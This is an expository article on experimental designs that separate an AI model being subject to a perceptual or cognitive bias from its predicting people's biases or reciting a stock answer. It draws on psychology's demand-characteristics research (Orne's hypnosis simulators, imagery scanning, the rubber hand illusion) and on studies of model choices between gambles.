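# Experimental designs that separate being subject to a bias from modeling it

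## Having a bias, predicting a bias and repeating a known answer

The Ebbinghaus figure shows two equal discs, one surrounded by small circles and the other by large ones. To most people, the disc among the small circles looks bigger. Some AI models that accept images give the same answer, much as text models often reproduce errors that psychologists have found in human judgment. The answer alone does not show whether the model makes the error itself or has learned that people make it. Researchers have designed experiments to tell the two apart.

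Watanabe (2026), in *Classical visual illusions in vision-language models under an instruction ladder*, gave two models from the AI company Anthropic new drawings of the figure and asked which disc looked larger, allowing "same" as an answer. Whenever Claude Sonnet 5.5 named a side, it picked the disc among the small circles. Its answer switched sides when Watanabe swapped the two rings of surrounding circles. Without the rings, it answered "same" when the discs were equal and picked the larger disc when one was 10% larger. So neither a habit of naming one side nor poor vision accounts for the result. The rings may distort the model's own comparison of sizes, or the model may have learned how people describe such figures. Watanabe concludes that the data cannot distinguish these explanations.

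### Where the ambiguity comes from

A language model is a program that generates text one piece at a time. Its developers first train it on a very large collection of writing. The program predicts the next piece of a text, and the training procedure compares the prediction with what the author wrote, then slightly adjusts the program's internal numbers to make the correct continuation more likely next time. Developers then train the program further to answer questions and follow instructions.

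A vision-language model takes images and text as input and outputs text. *Vision Language Models are Biased* (Vo, Dang and colleagues, 2025) explains that developers build these models around a language model, which they either train on text alone and then connect to an image encoder, or train on text and images together. Either way, some of what the model learns about pictures comes from text. For example, a model trained on a sentence stating that the US flag has 13 stripes can use that to answer a question about a picture of the flag without counting the stripes.

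Some human writing contains an error, as when a gambler explains why red is due. Other writing describes one, as when a textbook prints the Ebbinghaus figure and reports both what people see and the measured sizes. A system that learns to continue both kinds of text can learn the biased answer from either. *Mimicry Without Understanding* (Yechiam and Tarabeih, 2026) found that the more loss aversion (giving losses more weight than equal gains) a scientific report described, the more of it models showed in their own choices after reading the report, even though the reports presented it as a bias.

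The same problem arises in studies of conformity. In Solomon Asch's conformity experiment, a participant matches lines by length after several people secretly working with the experimenter have all given the same wrong answer aloud. About a third of participants go along with them. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (Bose, 2026) identifies at least three competing explanations for cases where a language model also goes along with a wrong majority. The model may be generally susceptible to social pressure. It may have recognized the experiment and produced the behavior expected of a participant. Or it may be reproducing response statistics it memorized, since the training text contains detailed accounts of these experiments, including their results.

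### Rival explanations of a biased answer

A bias is an error that tends in a predictable direction rather than varying at random. In *Judgment under Uncertainty*, Tversky and Kahneman (1974) traced several biases to heuristics, rules of thumb that usually work well but go wrong in predictable ways. They gave the example of judging distance. People rely partly on how sharp an object looks, so they overestimate distances when visibility is poor and underestimate them when it is good. Relying on heuristics produces similar biases in judgments of probability.

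An illusion is an error of this kind in perception. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Perception* (2005) defines it as perceiving an ordinary object that appears other than it is. That definition concerns experience, which experiments on models can leave aside. In *The Illusion-Illusion*, for instance, Ullman (2024) treats an illusion as a gap between how the world is and how it seems, and declines to argue about whether machines subjectively sense that gap.

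A system is *subject to a bias* when the biasing feature distorts the process that produces the system's own judgment. In the Ebbinghaus figure, the biasing feature is the rings of circles, which are the *inducer*, the part of an image that causes the illusion. Calling a system subject to a bias does not imply that it is conscious, but it does assume that the system has a judgment of its own, which some would deny of a text predictor.

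A system *models a bias* if it represents how people err and can predict their errors, whether or not its own judgment shares them. In *Predicting Biased Human Decision-Making with Large Language Models in Conversational Settings* (2026), researchers had models predict individual people's choices on problems that bring out biases. The predictions were more accurate when the models had the person's preceding conversation as well as demographic details. A correct prediction of a biased choice names the biased option, so a researcher who only counted biased answers would mistake it for evidence that the model is biased.

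A *stock answer* is the familiar response to a recognized figure or puzzle, given without regard to the details of the case at hand. "Two" is the stock answer to how many legs a chicken has, and a model may give it for a picture of a chicken with three. Modeling a human bias means predicting how it varies with such details. In *Quantifying the Ebbinghaus figure effect*, Knol, Huys and colleagues (2015) had twelve people compare a ringed disc with a disc standing alone, across 27 combinations of disc size, ring size and distance. A third of the combinations produced no illusion. The ringed disc looked bigger than it was only when the surrounding circles were small and close and the disc itself was small or medium; in the remaining cases it looked smaller. A system that predicted this pattern would be modeling people, while one that said the disc among small circles looked bigger in every drawing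 would be giving the stock answer.

Some answers that appear to show a bias instead reflect a *response preference*, a tendency to favor one option, word or position whatever the stimulus. On a multiple-choice quiz in *Seeing Is Locating* (2026), the model GPT-6 Luna selected the first option in 97% of queries. In *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) asked 15 vision-language models pairs of opposite questions about illusion figures, such as whether two lines were the same length and whether they were different. The smallest model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, repeated its answer in 47% of pairs, so its answers provide almost no information about the pictures. Preferences also change with the prompt (the text that a user gives the model). In *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026), adding the words "Let's think step by step" greatly reduced the effect of an option's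 position for almost all models.

A model may also be unable to detect the difference in question and fall back on a guess or a default. People can detect a 2% size difference between discs without rings, according to work that Wincza, Hartley and colleagues (2025) cite in *Specific visual expertise reduces susceptibility to visual illusions*, so they have little trouble here, but a model has to be tested separately. In Watanabe's experiment, Claude Haiku 5.5, with its step-by-step thinking off, named the illusion side in 48% of the answers that named a side. Guessing or a fixed preference would produce about the same result, which makes Haiku a useful contrast to Sonnet.

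Finally, the model may be following what seem to be the prompt's instructions. "Which circle is bigger?" can be about the circles' actual sizes or how big they look. Shinozaki, Doi and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Vision-Language Models Distinguish between the Actual and Apparent Features*, therefore gave each model an *actual question*, about how an image is, and an *apparent question*, about how it looks, and explained the difference in the instructions. Small hints also affect the answers. When Ullman began the prompt by calling the image a visual illusion, three leading models of 2024 reported illusions in almost every image, including those that had none.

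For choices and opinions, the corresponding pair is an *own-judgment question*, which asks what the model itself judges or would choose, and a *prediction question*, which asks what people would judge or choose. The apparent question can be read as either. "Which circle looks bigger?" doesn't specify to whom, so a model can answer for itself or for people in general. Shinozaki and colleagues added "to you", but a model may still answer for people in general.

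### The Ebbinghaus figure worked through

Suppose that the small circles surround the left disc. In the original figure, the discs are equal but the left one looks bigger. An experimenter can make two more images from it. An *altered image* resembles a classic illusion, but things in it are as they appear. Ullman calls such images illusion-illusions, and Shinozaki and colleagues call them fake illusions. Here, the altered image keeps the rings, but the left disc really is bigger. The *matched control* is the original figure with the inducer removed, leaving two equal discs on a blank background. The table gives the answer each explanation predicts.

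| Explanation | Original, actual | Original, apparent | Altered, actual | Altered, apparent | Control, actual | Control, apparent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject to the bias | left | left | left | left | same | same |
| Subject to the bias, but able to measure | same | left | left | left | same | same |
| Models the bias and answers as a person would | left | left | left | left | same | same |
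| Models the bias and keeps its own, undistorted judgment apart | same | left | left | left | same | same |
| Stock answer: equal, though the left one looks bigger | same | left | same | left | same | same |
| Preference for "left" | left | left | left | left | left | left |
| Preference for "same", or cannot resolve the difference | same | same | same | same | same | same |
| Models the bias but takes every question to be about looks | left | left | left | left | same | same |

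The actual question about the altered image distinguishes a recited answer from an observed one. Any process that takes the sizes from the picture answers "left", while a model that recognizes the figure and recites the textbook answers "same", as several models have done. The apparent question about that image cannot make this distinction, because the recited and observed answers are both "left". A "same" on the altered image could still come from coarse vision or a tendency to give that answer. Shinozaki and colleagues therefore made a control for every altered image as well, removing the rings and leaving two unequal discs. A model that can tell the discs apart should answer "left".

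The matched control reveals a preference for answering "left", because nothing in that image favors either side. Exchanging the rings, as Watanabe did, also reveals this preference. However, some figures remain recognizable without their inducer, so the stock answer may also appear on the control, where the table predicts "same".

The actual question about the original image separates observers who distinguish the true size from how it looks from those who do not. Answering "same" and "left" on the original does not show that a model merely knows about the illusion, because people give those answers too. Shinozaki and colleagues asked 52 people both questions and took the most common answer to each question for each image. For 62.5% of the illusion images, these answers were right about both the actual figure and how it looked. For the other 37.5%, they were right only about how it looked.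 These people were presumably subject to the illusions throughout, yet their answers fall partly in the first row of the table and partly in the second.

Several rows of the table are identical, including those for the two most important explanations. A system that is subject to the illusion gives the same six answers as one that answers the way a person would. A system that is subject to the illusion but able to measure gives the same answers as one that predicts people's impressions without sharing them. Other drawings of the same kind would not help much, because the more accurately a system models people's errors, the fewer the images on which its answers differ from those of a system that makes the errors itself.

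Experimenters therefore look for a *dissociation*, a result in which a manipulation changes one kind of answer but not the other. For example, information about how people behave should improve a prediction of people without changing an independent judgment. Some dissociations prove little. In the second and fourth rows, removing the rings changes the apparent answer but not the actual one, and the two rows still match.

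The entries that say "left" also rest on an assumption about people that holds less firmly than the textbooks suggest. In *Subjective Size Perception Depends on Central Visual Cortical Magnification in Human V1*, small surrounding circles made the disc look bigger to some participants and smaller to about as many others, so the average effect vanished. Large circles made the disc look smaller to most participants. Training also makes a difference. Wincza and colleagues showed people Ebbinghaus figures in which one disc was 2% to 18% larger, but the rings were arranged to make the other look larger. Students picked the larger disc 29% of the time, well below the 50% expected from guessing, while radiologists and other specialists in reading medical images picked it 49% of the time.

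What people see in an illusion depends on the drawing and on the people, so an experimenter needs human answers to the exact images used in the experiment. Shinozaki and colleagues had to discard their version of the Ponzo illusion, in which converging lines make two equal bars look unequal, because only 28.9% of participants saw a difference. Watanabe collected no human data and took the expected direction of each illusion from earlier research. This leaves some doubt about whether people would see the less familiar drawings as expected, but little about the standard Ebbinghaus arrangement.

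### Mixed cases and practical stakes

More than one of these explanations can be true at once. A psychologist who teaches the Ebbinghaus figure still sees one disc as bigger, expects her students to see it too, and can recite the textbook answer. A model could likewise have the bias, predict it in others and repeat a known answer, and different models could give the same answer for different reasons. When models' answers stay the same after a figure is altered, Sun and colleagues attribute this to memory in OpenAI's GPT-5, to conflict between memory and the image in Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, and to weak vision in some of Alibaba's Qwen models.

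Having a bias and being able to predict it can each occur without the other. Someone who has never held a ruler to the figure is subject to the illusion and has no reason to suspect an error. The separation is clearer in some artificial networks that process only images, which reproduce classic illusions though they have learned nothing about what people report. Conversely, a short program without the bias could count the pixels in each disc, find the counts equal, and use a one-line rule to predict that people will choose the disc among the smaller circles.

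The difference between having a bias and predicting it determines what a model can be used for. Shinozaki and colleagues give the example of a person who refers to "the larger red circle" when the two circles are the same size. A model that only measures the circles will find that neither is larger, but one that can predict how the figure looks to people can work out which circle the speaker means, even if it isn't susceptible to the illusion itself.

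Wincza and colleagues tested specialists in medical images partly because misleading surroundings may interfere with judgments of size in a scan. A model used to check a specialist's reading could warn of this error if it predicted the error without making it. If it had the same distortion, it would produce the same mistaken reading, and the specialist might well take the agreement for a second opinion.

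## How psychologists separated real effects from imitated ones

Psychologists faced this problem with people long before anyone tested a language model. Participants often guess what the researcher hopes to find, and many want to help. If they act on the guess, the researcher gets the expected result whether or not the effect exists. *The nature of hypnosis* (Orne, 1959) introduced the term *demand characteristics* for the cues that convey an experiment's hypothesis to its participants. These cues can come from the instructions, the experimenter's behavior, campus rumor or the procedure itself.

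Martin Orne, then a hypnosis researcher at Harvard, gave two psychology classes nearly identical lectures with a demonstration of hypnosis. In one class, the demonstrators' dominant hand went rigid, which does not happen spontaneously under hypnosis. An experimenter later hypnotized nine volunteers from each class. The dominant hand went rigid in five of the nine who had seen this happen and in none of the others. The experimenter knew neither which lecture a volunteer had attended nor which hand was dominant, so he could not have prompted the behavior. The volunteers had learned from the lecture how a hypnotized person behaves.

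### Faking hypnosis

Deeply hypnotized people report seeing someone who is not there, and they tolerate painful stimuli without flinching. Skeptics have long suspected them of acting. Comparing the same person awake and hypnotized cannot rule this out, because participants can tell that the researcher will compare the two performances, and they may hold back while awake. Orne needed a comparison group that received all the same cues as hypnotized participants but was not hypnotized.

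Orne's solution was the *real-simulator design*, described in detail in *The simulation of hypnosis* (Orne, 1971). The simulators are people who cannot be hypnotized. They must score below 4 on two standard scales of susceptibility and then resist hypnosis in at least two more sessions, preferably with different hypnotists. One researcher tells them to pretend to be excellent hypnotic subjects in front of a second researcher, the hypnotist, who does not know who is pretending. The first researcher does not coach them. If a simulator asks how quickly a good subject reacts, the researcher says to do whatever seems right. Simulators are also told that the hypnotist will stop the session if they are caught, so they can take its continuing as a sign of success.

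People simulated hypnosis convincingly only when the hypnotist did not know they were simulating. When the hypnotist knew, they smiled with embarrassment and asked whether they were doing all right. Orne had expected to spot simulators easily, but in 1959 he put his error rate at about 20%, and in 1971 he recalled that at first he had done no better than chance. While watching simulators he had instructed himself, he noticed a dozen blatant mistakes, but he could not use them to identify simulators when he did not know who was simulating.

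Using people who resist hypnosis as simulators makes the two groups different from the start, so some critics proposed using easily hypnotized people instead. Orne objected that such people may slip into hypnosis while pretending, or draw on their memories of it. If they then behaved like the hypnotized group, this could be because both groups were hypnotized.

Orne first applied the design to an experiment in which hypnotized people estimated the sizes of coins. Earlier researchers had told participants under hypnosis that they were poor, then that they were rich, each time suggesting that they forget what had gone before. The participants judged coins to be larger when "poor", and the researchers concluded that a person's needs and values alter perception. Orne ran the procedure with seven hypnotized participants and 11 simulators, and both groups produced the original pattern. Two judges,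 who had not seen the size estimates, read interviews with the participants and rated what each thought the hypothesis was. All 12 participants whose estimates were significantly larger in the poor state had guessed it. Of the five who showed no significant difference, four had missed it, according to at least one judge.

A result like this shows that an unhypnotized person can work out the expected behavior from the procedure and produce it. The coin experiment therefore could not support its designers' conclusion. The hypnotized participants were not necessarily faking, because the two groups would also give the same estimates if hypnosis really did change how large a coin looks and simulators guessed that it would. In Orne's tests with electric shocks, simulators flinched less than the hypnotized group but afterwards described pain that they had suppressed, while hypnotized participants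 described little or none. If their accounts are accurate, the groups had different experiences even though they behaved alike.

A difference between the groups is more informative than no difference. Simulators do what they think a hypnotized person would do, based on the available cues. When hypnotized participants do something else, trying to play that role cannot explain their behavior.

Orne found a difference between hypnotized participants and simulators, who were only pretending to be hypnotized, by suggesting a hallucination. An associate sat in a chair in full view until the participant's eyes were closed, then silently moved behind the participant. The hypnotist told the participant to open their eyes and see the associate still in the chair, then to turn around and say who was standing there. Hypnotized participants almost always reported seeing the associate in both places. Of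 about 30 simulators, only two did. Most of the others claimed to see nobody behind them or not to recognize the person. They later explained that they had already agreed the associate was in the chair, so he could not also be behind them. Orne called the hypnotized participants' tolerance of the contradiction "trance logic".

Even when hypnotized subjects and simulators behave differently, hypnosis may not be the cause, because the groups differ in other ways. Simulators have something to hide, which makes them cautious, and they tend to answer ambiguous questions with "I don't know." They also belong to the small minority of people who cannot be hypnotized. Orne accepted that ruling out these explanations might require more control groups.

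One way around the problem is to remove the simulator's reason for pretending. Orne and two colleagues suggested to hypnotized participants that for 48 hours they would run a hand through their hair whenever they heard the word "experiment". A secretary then used the word in passing as they left and when they came back the next day. The most hypnotizable participants responded to her as readily as to the hypnotist. No simulator responded to her on both days, so even people alert to tricks had not realized that she was part of the test. An earlier attempt had failed. *The disappearing hypnotist* (Evans and Orne, 1971) reports that simulators went on faking through a staged power failure, apparently because they suspected that someone was still watching. The experimenters could therefore conclude nothing from how the hypnotized group behaved.

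### Predicting the results of an imagery experiment

Screening people repeatedly to find suitable simulators, and keeping the hypnotist from knowing who is simulating, takes a lot of work. *Demand characteristics and the concept of quasi-controls* (Orne, 1969) also discusses an easier method, in which researchers describe the procedure to people who do not go through it and ask how they would respond. Psychologists soon used this method in a dispute over mental images.

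In 1978 Stephen Kosslyn, Thomas Ball and Brian Reiser had people memorize a map of a fictional island with seven landmarks. Participants then closed their eyes, pictured the map and concentrated on one landmark. When they heard the name of another, they imagined a black speck flying straight to it and pressed a button when it arrived. Their response times increased almost linearly with the distance between the landmarks on the map. Kosslyn's group concluded that mental images preserve distances, so moving attention across an image takes time, much as moving the eyes across a picture does.

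The cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn argued instead that people asked to imagine a speck crossing a map take the task to be acting out what would happen if they really watched one. They know that a longer journey at the same speed takes longer, so they wait longer before pressing the button for longer distances. They need not be cheating or even aware of doing this. They draw on what Pylyshyn called *tacit knowledge*, which guides what people do even if they can't state it. On this account, the response times reflect what people believe about seeing, and would be the same whatever format the mind uses to store a map.

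If that is right, people should be able to produce the same data without imagining anything. In 1980 David Mitchell and Charles Richman described the scanning task to people and asked them to estimate how long scanning between different pairs of landmarks would take. The estimates rose with distance, as the measured times had. As with Orne's simulators, the match showed that ordinary participants know enough to produce the result, but not that the participants who scanned their images had used that knowledge. An effect can be real even if people can predict it, just as a heavier suitcase really is harder to lift even though people expect it to be.

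Later evidence was less favorable to Pylyshyn. In 1985, Michel Denis and Maryvonne Carfantan gave people without training in psychology a questionnaire about imagery experiments. Most correctly predicted that imagery helps with learning, but few predicted the scanning results. How the question is asked may explain part of the conflict, since someone looking at two particular landmarks has an obvious reason to give the longer route a longer time. A failed prediction is also weak evidence against tacit knowledge, because knowledge that people cannot state may still affect when they press a button.

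Both sides therefore looked for tasks on which their explanations predicted different results. Pylyshyn and Liam Bannon had people judge the compass direction from one landmark to another on an imagined map, without asking them to imagine any movement. Distance no longer affected response times, which is hard to explain if crossing an image always takes time. On the other side, Ronald Finke and Steven Pinker showed people a few dots, removed them, then displayed an arrow and asked whether it pointed at a place where a dot had been. Nobody had mentioned scanning, yet responses took longer when the dot had been farther from the arrow. The participants could not have been following an instruction to act out a journey, although Pylyshyn could still reply that they had chosen to imagine one.

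### Expecting to feel a rubber hand

Decades later, researchers used the same test to study the rubber hand illusion. An experimenter hides a participant's hand, places a rubber hand in view and strokes both with brushes. When the strokes coincide, many people report that the rubber hand feels like their own. The usual explanation is that the brain combines what the person sees and feels.

Researchers studying the rubber hand illusion had long used two controls for demand characteristics. In one condition, they stroked the real and rubber hands out of time with each other. They also mixed statements about the illusion with statements that were not supposed to describe it, such as that the participant's own hand was turning rubbery. Someone who was merely being agreeable should agree with every statement, whether or not the strokes were in time. That reasoning holds only if participants expect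 the same thing from every statement and from both kinds of stroking.

Peter Lush, a psychologist at the University of Sussex, tested this assumption in 2020. According to the University of Sussex's *New paper points the finger at the Rubber Hand Illusion*, participants read a description of the procedure, watched a video about a minute long and filled in a questionnaire about what they would expect to feel. No one stroked their hands. They expected to agree more with the illusion statements than with the control statements, and to feel the illusion more when the strokes were in time than when they were out of time, much as people in published experiments had reported. The standard controls therefore cannot distinguish the illusion from an expectation of it.

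As with the island map, accurate expectations show that the usual experiment cannot exclude suggestion, but not whether suggestion is at work. The design therefore does not support the University of Sussex's announcement that the study showed the response to be partly or entirely an effect of suggestion.

More direct evidence came from a study of 353 participants, which one of the researchers summarized in *What's up with the rubber hand illusion?* (2020). People who responded more readily to suggestion in a hypnotic setting tended to report a stronger sense of owning the rubber hand. They also tended to misjudge the position of their hidden hand more, a measure that researchers often treat as harder to fake. Lush, Seth and Dienes (2021) applied the expectancy test to such measures in *Hypothesis awareness confounds asynchronous control conditions in indirect measures* and found that the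 comparison between the two kinds of stroking was compromised there too.

In 2022, Mel Slater and Henrik Ehrsson reanalyzed the data from the 353 participants. At every level of suggestibility, synchronized strokes produced higher ratings and larger errors in locating the hidden hand than unsynchronized strokes did. In their statistical model, the timing of the strokes mattered two to three times as much as the other factors. Suggestibility contributed modestly, and participants' stated expectations contributed almost nothing. Slater and Ehrsson concluded that the illusion comes mainly from combining sight and touch.

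People who hardly respond to suggestion still showed the difference, which is good evidence that suggestibility is not the whole explanation. It is weaker evidence against expectation, because a person who scores low on suggestibility can still report what seems to be wanted, and some participants may only work out what that is once the brushes start moving. The dispute is hard to settle partly because changing the timing of the strokes changes both the sensory input and the participant's idea of what should happen. A better control would separate the two, for instance by leading participants to expect the illusion from strokes that are out of time.

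Corneille and Lush argue in *Sixty years after Orne's American Psychologist article* that demand characteristics can change what people experience, as well as what they say. Someone who expects the rubber hand to feel like their own may come to feel that it does. Their report is then honest, but the experience does not arise in the way the standard theory describes.

### A distortion that should cancel out

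The painter El Greco gave his figures unnaturally long bodies, and in the early 1900s an expert proposed that astigmatism had stretched his view of the world. The Association for Psychological Science's *A New Look at Perception (Thank you, El Greco)* points out that if El Greco saw everything stretched, he saw his canvas stretched too. The two distortions would cancel, so a figure that looked right to him on the canvas would have had normal proportions.

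Chaz Firestone and Brian Scholl, then both at Yale, turned this mistake into a test in *“Top-Down” Effects Where None Should Be Found* (2014). They doubted the many studies reporting that people's moods, beliefs and abilities change how things look. They looked for a measuring device that the supposed distortion should affect just as much as the thing measured, so that a real change in appearance would not show up in the measurements.

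*Trapped in a tight spot* (Collier and Lawson, 2018) describes one of the psychologists' targets, an experiment by Jeanine Stefanucci and Michael Geuss. Participants looked at an opening between two poles, imagined walking through it and told the experimenter how far to pull out a tape measure to match its width. Some held a long rod across the body, and some held their arms out as if they had one. Both groups gave narrower estimates than people with their arms at their sides. Others wore the same kind of rod on a backpack and kept their arms down, and their estimates were not reduced in the same way. Stefanucci and Geuss concluded that an opening looks narrower when a person's body is effectively wider.

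Suppose that holding the rod makes any opening look 5% narrower, so an 80 cm opening looks 76 cm wide. The tape measure's length still looks normal because it is not something to walk through, so the participant stops the experimenter at 76 cm. Firestone and Scholl replaced the tape with a second, adjustable opening that participants also imagined walking through. If the rod makes both openings look 5% narrower, they will appear to match when the second is also 80 cm wide. The same holds for any percentage, as long as the rod affects both openings equally.

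A real effect on perception should therefore have vanished. Firestone and Scholl found that participants with the rod still set the second opening narrower than participants without it, so something other than the look of the opening had changed their answers. The effect disappeared when participants received a convincing explanation for holding the rod. Without an explanation, people who have to hold a long rod while judging a gap can easily guess what the rod is for, and such guesses probably produced the effect.

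Firestone and Scholl got a similar result for a claim that recalling one's own unethical behavior makes a room look darker. The original participants had rated the room's brightness with a number from 1 to 7. Participants in the new version rated it by choosing one of seven gray patches. If the claim were true, the patches should have looked darker too, canceling the effect, but participants who recalled unethical behavior still chose darker patches.

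Collier and Lawson tested another condition in which the effect should be absent. According to the theory behind the rod experiment, a gap looks narrower only to someone who intends to pass through it. They gave 36 people a pair of gloves, one of them padded. The smallest gap the padded hand could pass through was 10.4 cm, compared with 9.6 cm for the other hand. Contrary to the theory, people who did not intend to reach through the gap still judged it narrower when using the padded hand. In a second experiment, people who did intend to reach through, but were given a cover story for how they held their hands, showed no effect.

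The argument from canceling depends on the two distortions being equal. *Are Effects of Action on Perception Real?* raises this objection and calls for more evidence, because only one of Firestone and Scholl's experiments had tried to keep the effects of action the same for the object and the measuring device. In the example above, if the rod shrank the first opening by 5% but the second by only 3%, participants would set the second to about 78 cm, so a real change in appearance would produce a measured effect where none was expected. A large mismatch seems unlikely for two similar openings, and the cover-story result does not depend on the distortions being equal.

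A missing effect does not prove that perception is unchanged, because a real distortion would also alter how the test image looks, which could cancel the effect. *Lifting the veil*, a study of derealization, a state in which the world seems unreal and often less vivid, found no difference in how participants judged the vividness of an image. But if everything looked duller to people in that state, the image would too. The researchers considered this explanation unlikely, partly because they had asked participants to compare the image with their everyday experience.

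All four lines of research depend on finding a condition in which the real effect and its imitation would produce different results. In the hallucination test, the simulators showed what imitation would look like. At the second opening, only imitation should have produced an effect, the reverse of the usual situation. The expectancy studies of the island map and the rubber hand showed that the original experiments had no condition that could separate the two, so both disputes continued until researchers tried other tasks and analyses.

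## Comparing the model's own judgment with its prediction of people

The researchers who used the island map could compare what participants did with what other people expected them to do. They needed a separate group for each because someone who has just predicted a result may then produce it. A language model can supply both answers if an experimenter asks it to make a choice and then asks, in a new conversation with no record of the first, what people would choose. Real people's answers to the same items provide a third measure. Much of this work uses choices between gambles, for which psychologists have collected thousands of human answers.

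### Scoring one choice three ways

Suppose a person can choose between $3,000 for certain and an 80% chance of $4,000. The *expected value* of an option is the sum of its payoffs, each multiplied by its probability, so the gamble's expected value is $3,200. Taking the certain $3,000 is not an error in itself, since a person may reasonably give up $200 on average to avoid the risk of getting nothing.

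The error appears when the same person then chooses between a 25% chance of $3,000 and a 20% chance of $4,000, with both probabilities a quarter of what they were in the first choice. Let u(x) be how much the person values x dollars, with u(0) = 0. Someone who prefers a certain $3,000 to an 80% chance of $4,000 has u(3,000) > 0.8 × u(4,000). Multiplying both sides by 0.25 gives 0.25 × u(3,000) > 0.20 × u(4,000), so this person should also prefer the 25% chance of $3,000. Kahneman and Tversky reported in 1979 that many people switch to the 20% chance of $4,000.

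A bias score can therefore be the percentage who choose the $3,000 when it is certain, minus the percentage who choose it when it has only a 25% chance of paying out. If 80% of people choose it in the first case and 40% in the second, the human score is 40. The model's own score is calculated from its answers to the own-judgment question, and its predicted score from its answers to the prediction question. The numbers in the table are illustrative.

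| Own score | Predicted score | Human score | What the pattern suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 40 | The model predicts the bias accurately but does not show it in its own choices |
| 0 | 90 | 40 | The model predicts the right kind of error but far too much of it, perhaps as a stock answer |
| 0 | 0 | 40 | The model predicts that people will be as consistent as it is |
| 40 | 0 | 40 | The model shows the bias but does not predict it in people |
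| 40 | 25 | 40 | The model shows the bias and underestimates it in others |
| 40 | 40 | 40 | Several explanations fit |

A model that behaved just like a person might well underestimate the bias in others. *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational Than We Really Are* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2006 study by Faro and Rottenstreich, which found that people predict others' choices between gambles will be closer to risk-neutral (based on expected value alone) than their own choices are.

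If the model answered the own-judgment question by predicting people in general, it would give the same answer to both questions. A gap between the own and predicted scores therefore shows that the model's own answer comes from something other than that prediction, though that answer may still be distorted.

An experiment designed for another purpose found such a gap in OpenAI's GPT-3.5. In *Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models*, Sumita, Takeuchi and Kashima (2024) told the model that 80% of people preferred one of two answers to a question, then asked it which answer was better. They repeated the comparison with the statement favoring the other answer. GPT-3.5 sided with the supposed majority both times in 52% of pairs, compared with 25% expected from guessing. When they also asked it to answer as most people would, a technique that reduces bias in human crowdworkers, the figure rose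 to 96%.

Sumita and colleagues count this as a stronger bandwagon effect, but if 80% of people prefer an answer, it is correct to predict that most people would choose it. The request turned a question about GPT-3.5's own judgment into one about what people would choose, and the model used the information about the majority almost every time. Its own judgments followed the majority much less often, so it cannot have been simply predicting the majority in both cases. The same request barely changed its preference for longer answers or for the answer listed first, and the prompt contained no information about what people think of either.

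When the two scores agree, there are more possible explanations. The model may predict people's answers by assuming they would answer as it does. It may apply the same default to both questions, such as picking the first option or calculating expected values whenever a prompt contains probabilities and payoffs. It may also take "you" to mean a typical participant, especially if the prompt reads like the instructions for a psychology experiment, in which case both answers are predictions about people. Or the model could have the bias and separately know how common it is among people.

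### Nearly ten thousand gambles

Liu and colleagues tested models on choices13k, a collection of 13,006 choices between gambles, each answered by at least 15 people. They removed problems that hid the probabilities or gave participants no feedback, which left 9,831. The models, all from 2024, predicted what one person would choose, predicted what percentage of people would choose each gamble, and made their own choices. The researchers ran each task with and without an instruction to reason step by step. They tested Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus only on predicting one person, because of the cost.

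The researchers compared each set of answers with people's actual choices and with the rule of always taking the higher expected value. People's choices correlated at 0.48 with this rule, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no relationship. The table gives the models' correlations when they reasoned step by step.

| Model | Predictions with the rule | Own choices with the rule | Predictions with people | Own choices with people |
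|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.64 | 0.62 |
| GPT-4o | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.61 | 0.61 |

The paper's introduction gives 0.90 instead of 0.93 for GPT-4o's own choices, which does not change the conclusion. The stronger models predicted that people would nearly always choose the option with the higher expected value, and nearly always chose it themselves. GPT-4o's choices and predictions both follow this rule so closely that they must also resemble each other. The figures in the table imply a correlation of at least about 0.75 between them.

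Without step-by-step reasoning, the answers were much noisier. GPT-4o's predictions had a correlation of 0.28 with the expected-value rule, and its own choices had a correlation of 0.29. Correlations this low do not show whether the two sets of answers agreed on individual problems. To explain GPT-4 Turbo's predictions, the researchers fitted 18 theories of human choice to them. The best fit was a mixture in which the model usually weighted outcomes by their probabilities but sometimes ignored the probabilities.

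Even a perfect predictor can appear to expect unanimity when asked about one person at a time. If 80% of people prefer a gamble, the best guess about each of them is that gamble, so the predictor would name it every time. Asking for percentages avoids this problem. GPT-4o's percentages were closer to the true ones than its predictions of individuals were, with an average squared error of 0.13 instead of 0.16. But the percentages still had a correlation of 0.85 with the expected-value rule and only 0.58 with people's choices, so the format of the question does not explain the main result.

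Liu and colleagues conclude that the models assume people are more rational than they are, but the wording of the prompts could also explain the results. In all three tasks, the prompt said the choice was made "with the goal of maximizing the amount of dollars received". A model that takes this literally should calculate expected values both when it chooses and when it predicts someone else's choice, whatever it would otherwise predict about people.

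The bonus scheme also complicates the comparison. Participants received 10% of their result as a bonus, and nothing if the result was negative, so large losses cost them no more than small ones. Someone trying to earn the most should therefore sometimes take the gamble with the lower expected value, so some of the difference between people's choices and the expected-value rule may be good judgment.

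A follow-up experiment shows that GPT-4o's predictions did depend on who was choosing. Their correlation with the expected-value rule stayed between 0.96 and 0.97 when the prompt described a person's age and sex, but fell to 0.87 when it described a monkey. The predictions for a monkey correlated better with actual human choices (0.63) than the predictions for people did (at most 0.55). So the model could predict less rational choices, but did not do so when asked about a person.

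The question about the model's own choice also didn't cleanly test its own judgment. Liu and colleagues describe it as simulating participants, and in the prompt they promised the model the participants' cash bonus. A simulation suited their aim of testing whether models could stand in for people. But the close match between the two sets of answers does little to separate the model's own judgment from its predictions. GPT-4o may have projected its own choices onto people, calculated expected values in both cases because the prompt set that goal, or treated both questions as being about a participant.

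### Inferring what other people want

In another experiment, the same models judged what a person's choice shows about their preferences. If someone takes a bag containing one black candy over a bag with four candies of other colors, they probably like black candy a lot. If they had only one bag to choose from, taking it shows nothing about what they like. Earlier researchers had asked people to rank 47 such choices by how strongly each suggested that the person liked a particular item. Liu and colleagues had the models compare all 1,081 pairs of choices and built a ranking from the results.

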